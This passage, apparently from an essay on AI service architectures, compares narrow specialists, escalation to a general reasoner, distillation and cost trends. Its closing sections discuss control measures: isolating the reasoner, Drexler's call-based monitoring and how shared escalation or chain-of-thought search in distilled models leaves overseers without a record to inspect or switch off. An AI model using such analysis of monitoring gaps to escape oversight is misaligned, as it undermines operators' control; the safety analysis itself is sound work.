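On some tasks, a narrow system can check an answer that it couldn't have found, and recognizing a hard case takes almost no extra work. A Sudoku program that only propagates constraints can detect that it is stuck when cells are still empty and its rule no longer changes anything. A programming service can run its program on the examples in the problem statement and escalate the problem if the program fails.

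Without such a check, the specialist has to rely on a learned estimate of its own reliability, and these estimates vary in accuracy. The Tiny Recursive Model's stopping output was almost perfect at ranking Sudoku answers but often picked the wrong route through a maze. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the network chose the wrong move, but its separate estimate of who was winning usually rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it chose. A program that tried each legal move and compared these estimates could therefore flag many of the mistakes. Nobody has measured how many good moves it would also flag, and the worked example shows how much that matters.

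A fluent translation is harder to check. A specialist system may process a sentence it has misinterpreted just like a routine one, so detecting the difficulty would require much of the understanding it lacks.

Alazraki and colleagues found something similar when they tried to send each problem to the cheapest agent that could solve it. Established routers, which choose an agent from the task description, either did worse than using the largest agent for everything or failed to save much money, and many did both. Alazraki and colleagues think that in long tasks it is hard to tell from the description whether an agent will succeed.

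Their own method has every agent write a short plan before anyone starts work:

1. The system estimates the cost of each plan from the agent's price and the plan's length. It estimates the plan's value partly from the other agents' assessments.
2. It provisionally selects the plan with the best balance of cost and value.
3. Agents cheaper than the provisional winner may revise their plans, using a record of plans that won or lost earlier auctions.
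4. The system makes a final choice, and only the winning agent carries out its plan.

This reduced use of the largest agent by 52% and total cost by 35%, with a slightly higher success rate than the largest agent alone. A router seems to recognize hard cases better after the agents have done a little work on them.

A 35% saving is far smaller than the savings in the worked example, mostly because the largest agent cost only about seven times as much per token as the smallest, and long tasks made up a large part of the test set. Even if the smallest agent tried every task and passed on exactly the 40% it couldn't do, the cost would fall by only about 46%, assuming each attempt used the same number of tokens. Escalation saves a lot only when hard cases are rare and the reasoner is much more expensive than the specialist.

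A translation service can make a customer wait, but some services have to respond quickly. Driving is a bounded task with many rare cases, such as an overturned lorry or a police officer directing traffic against the lights. If a reasoner needs five seconds to interpret the officer's signals, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour will have gone nearly 140 metres. The fast component therefore has to detect immediately that the scene is unusual and do something safe while it waits, such as slowing down. It doesn't have to interpret the signals, but it does have to identify where the car can safely stop, which may also be a hard case in a tunnel or on a level crossing.

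### Copying the reasoner's work into a smaller model

The third arrangement uses the reasoner before the service launches. In distillation, developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs. Drexler expects this to be useful for making safe specialists. He argues that even if only an open-ended and possibly dangerous system could learn some skill, developers could transfer it to a compact system without the rest of the original's knowledge or goals. He adds that extracting a skill can be easier than learning it from experience.

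Whether this removes the need for search depends on what the small model copies. If it learns only the answers, it has to produce them in very few steps. Chess networks trained on Stockfish's evaluations can do this for many positions, but the experiments on long chains of shuffles suggest that such a model will fail on cases that need a lot of serial computation. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, harder tasks often inherently take more steps, and extra reinforcement learning doesn't seem to let the network do more of those steps in a single pass.

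If the small model instead learns to write out the reasoner's worked solutions, it can take as many steps as it needs. But it is then still searching, in its own chain of thought.

NVIDIA's contest specialists are the best available evidence on how distilled models handle hard cases. Both learned mostly from other models' solutions, and both needed several rounds of attempts and feedback to reach a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad problems. With a single attempt, the larger one scored below GLM-5.2, the model whose solutions it had learned from. So distilled models aren't limited to routine cases, at least when they can try many times and find out which attempts worked. These results don't show whether the missing points were concentrated in the hardest subtasks, which would matter most to someone planning to rely on distillation.

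The small model may have a gap on hard problems because the reasoner can supply correct solutions only to problems it solves, and developers often discard its failed attempts. The training data therefore contain fewer correct solutions as problems get harder, and none for problems the reasoner can't solve. The small model can solve those only by searching for itself or by training further with checkable rewards.

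An operator could also combine distillation with escalation by adding each of the reasoner's solutions to the specialist's next training set. Each kind of hard case would then need the reasoner only until the specialist had learned to handle it. This works well if the hard cases fall into a few recurring kinds. If most of them are new, as Hubinger and colleagues assume in their bit-counting model, the operator will have to keep sending them to the reasoner.

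### What hard cases cost

The worked example held prices fixed, but the price of AI changes quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined records of token prices with the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks in science, mathematics and software engineering. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten per year. The software estimate is much less certain than the others because it uses only 13 data points.

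Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose 3- to 18-fold per year. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate how both trends can hold at once. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best available result costs ten times as much as before.

Which trend applies to a service depends on its hard cases. If their difficulty stays the same, the reasoner gets cheaper. Suppose the reasoner's price falls fivefold each year while the specialist's stays the same. After two years, the reasoner's cost per case falls from 1,000 units to 40, and the cost of imperfect escalation falls from 58.5 to 3.3. Sending every case to the reasoner would then cost about 37 units more per case than escalating, and it would solve the one case in 500 that escalation misses. The extra cost is worth paying if each missed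 case does more than about 18,000 units of damage. At the original prices, the damage would have had to exceed 470,000 units.

Cheaper reasoning therefore makes a separate specialist less worth keeping, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences. The assumption about the specialist's price is a simplification, but Gundlach and colleagues found a difference in that direction. On the science benchmark, the price of the highest level of performance fell by a factor of 31 per year, compared with only 1.7 for the lowest.

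If only the newest models can solve the hard cases, the operator faces the rising trend instead. This could happen to a service that finds software flaws, for example, because attackers would look for whatever the current version misses.

For escalation, the price that matters is the price per completed task, which is less certain than the price per token. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the price per token of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. His three estimates of the price per completed task differed on whether it had risen or fallen, and he concludes that the data do not establish a decline. The main problem is that the tokens each model uses per task were counted only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months.

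Zhu also reports a much more optimistic estimate by Emberson and Roodman, who found that the cost of reaching a given level of task performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each level, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole market. His per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models on their list of cheapest options, so he can't test their result.

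Hard cases can also be handed to a person. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated in 2026 that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as human labour on tasks of a length they complete half the time. But if a person has to redo the half that fail, the total is at least 53% of the cost of using people for everything, plus the cost of checking which tasks failed.

### Where the general machinery goes

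Escalating hard cases keeps the specialist narrow, but the whole service still includes a general reasoner. If those cases do require general reasoning, escalation only changes which component does it. Soares would recognize this as one side of his dilemma, in which some service has enough general intelligence that the problem of controlling it returns.

The change still has some value for safety. The reasoner in the worked example sees fewer than 6% of cases. Its operators can give it one case at a time, erase its memory afterwards and let it do nothing except return an answer. Drexler points out that carrying out a task and accumulating what was learned are easy to separate in digital systems. He also points out that a system can't perform a task without the information the task requires. This limits how much information operators can withhold. Hard cases are often hard because they depend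 on unusual circumstances, so the reasoner may need to know a great deal about the customer or the situation.

Drexler's proposal to monitor systems by watching which services they call also becomes less effective. A system that organizes food production would normally call services that prepare and deliver food, so a call to one that synthesizes neurotoxins might trigger a warning. This works because each service does a recognizable job. If every specialist sends its hard cases to the same general reasoner, the call itself reveals almost nothing, and the monitor has to understand the content of the request. A service with a million cases a day would send the reasoner 57,500 of them, far more than a few people could read, and by design these would include the cases that no simple rule covers.

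Safeguards on the reasoner also do nothing about the 2,000 hard cases a day that the specialist keeps and gets wrong. And components can behave together in ways that none of them would alone. Drexler accepts that some configurations could produce unexpected kinds of harmful behaviour, though he thinks avoiding this is easier than controlling a general agent that modifies itself. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

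When a specialist uses a tool or escalates a hard case, it has to make a call, which leaves a record. A specialist distilled from worked solutions searches in its own chain of thought instead, so an operator who sees a small model with a narrow job has no record of calls and no separate component to inspect, limit or switch off.
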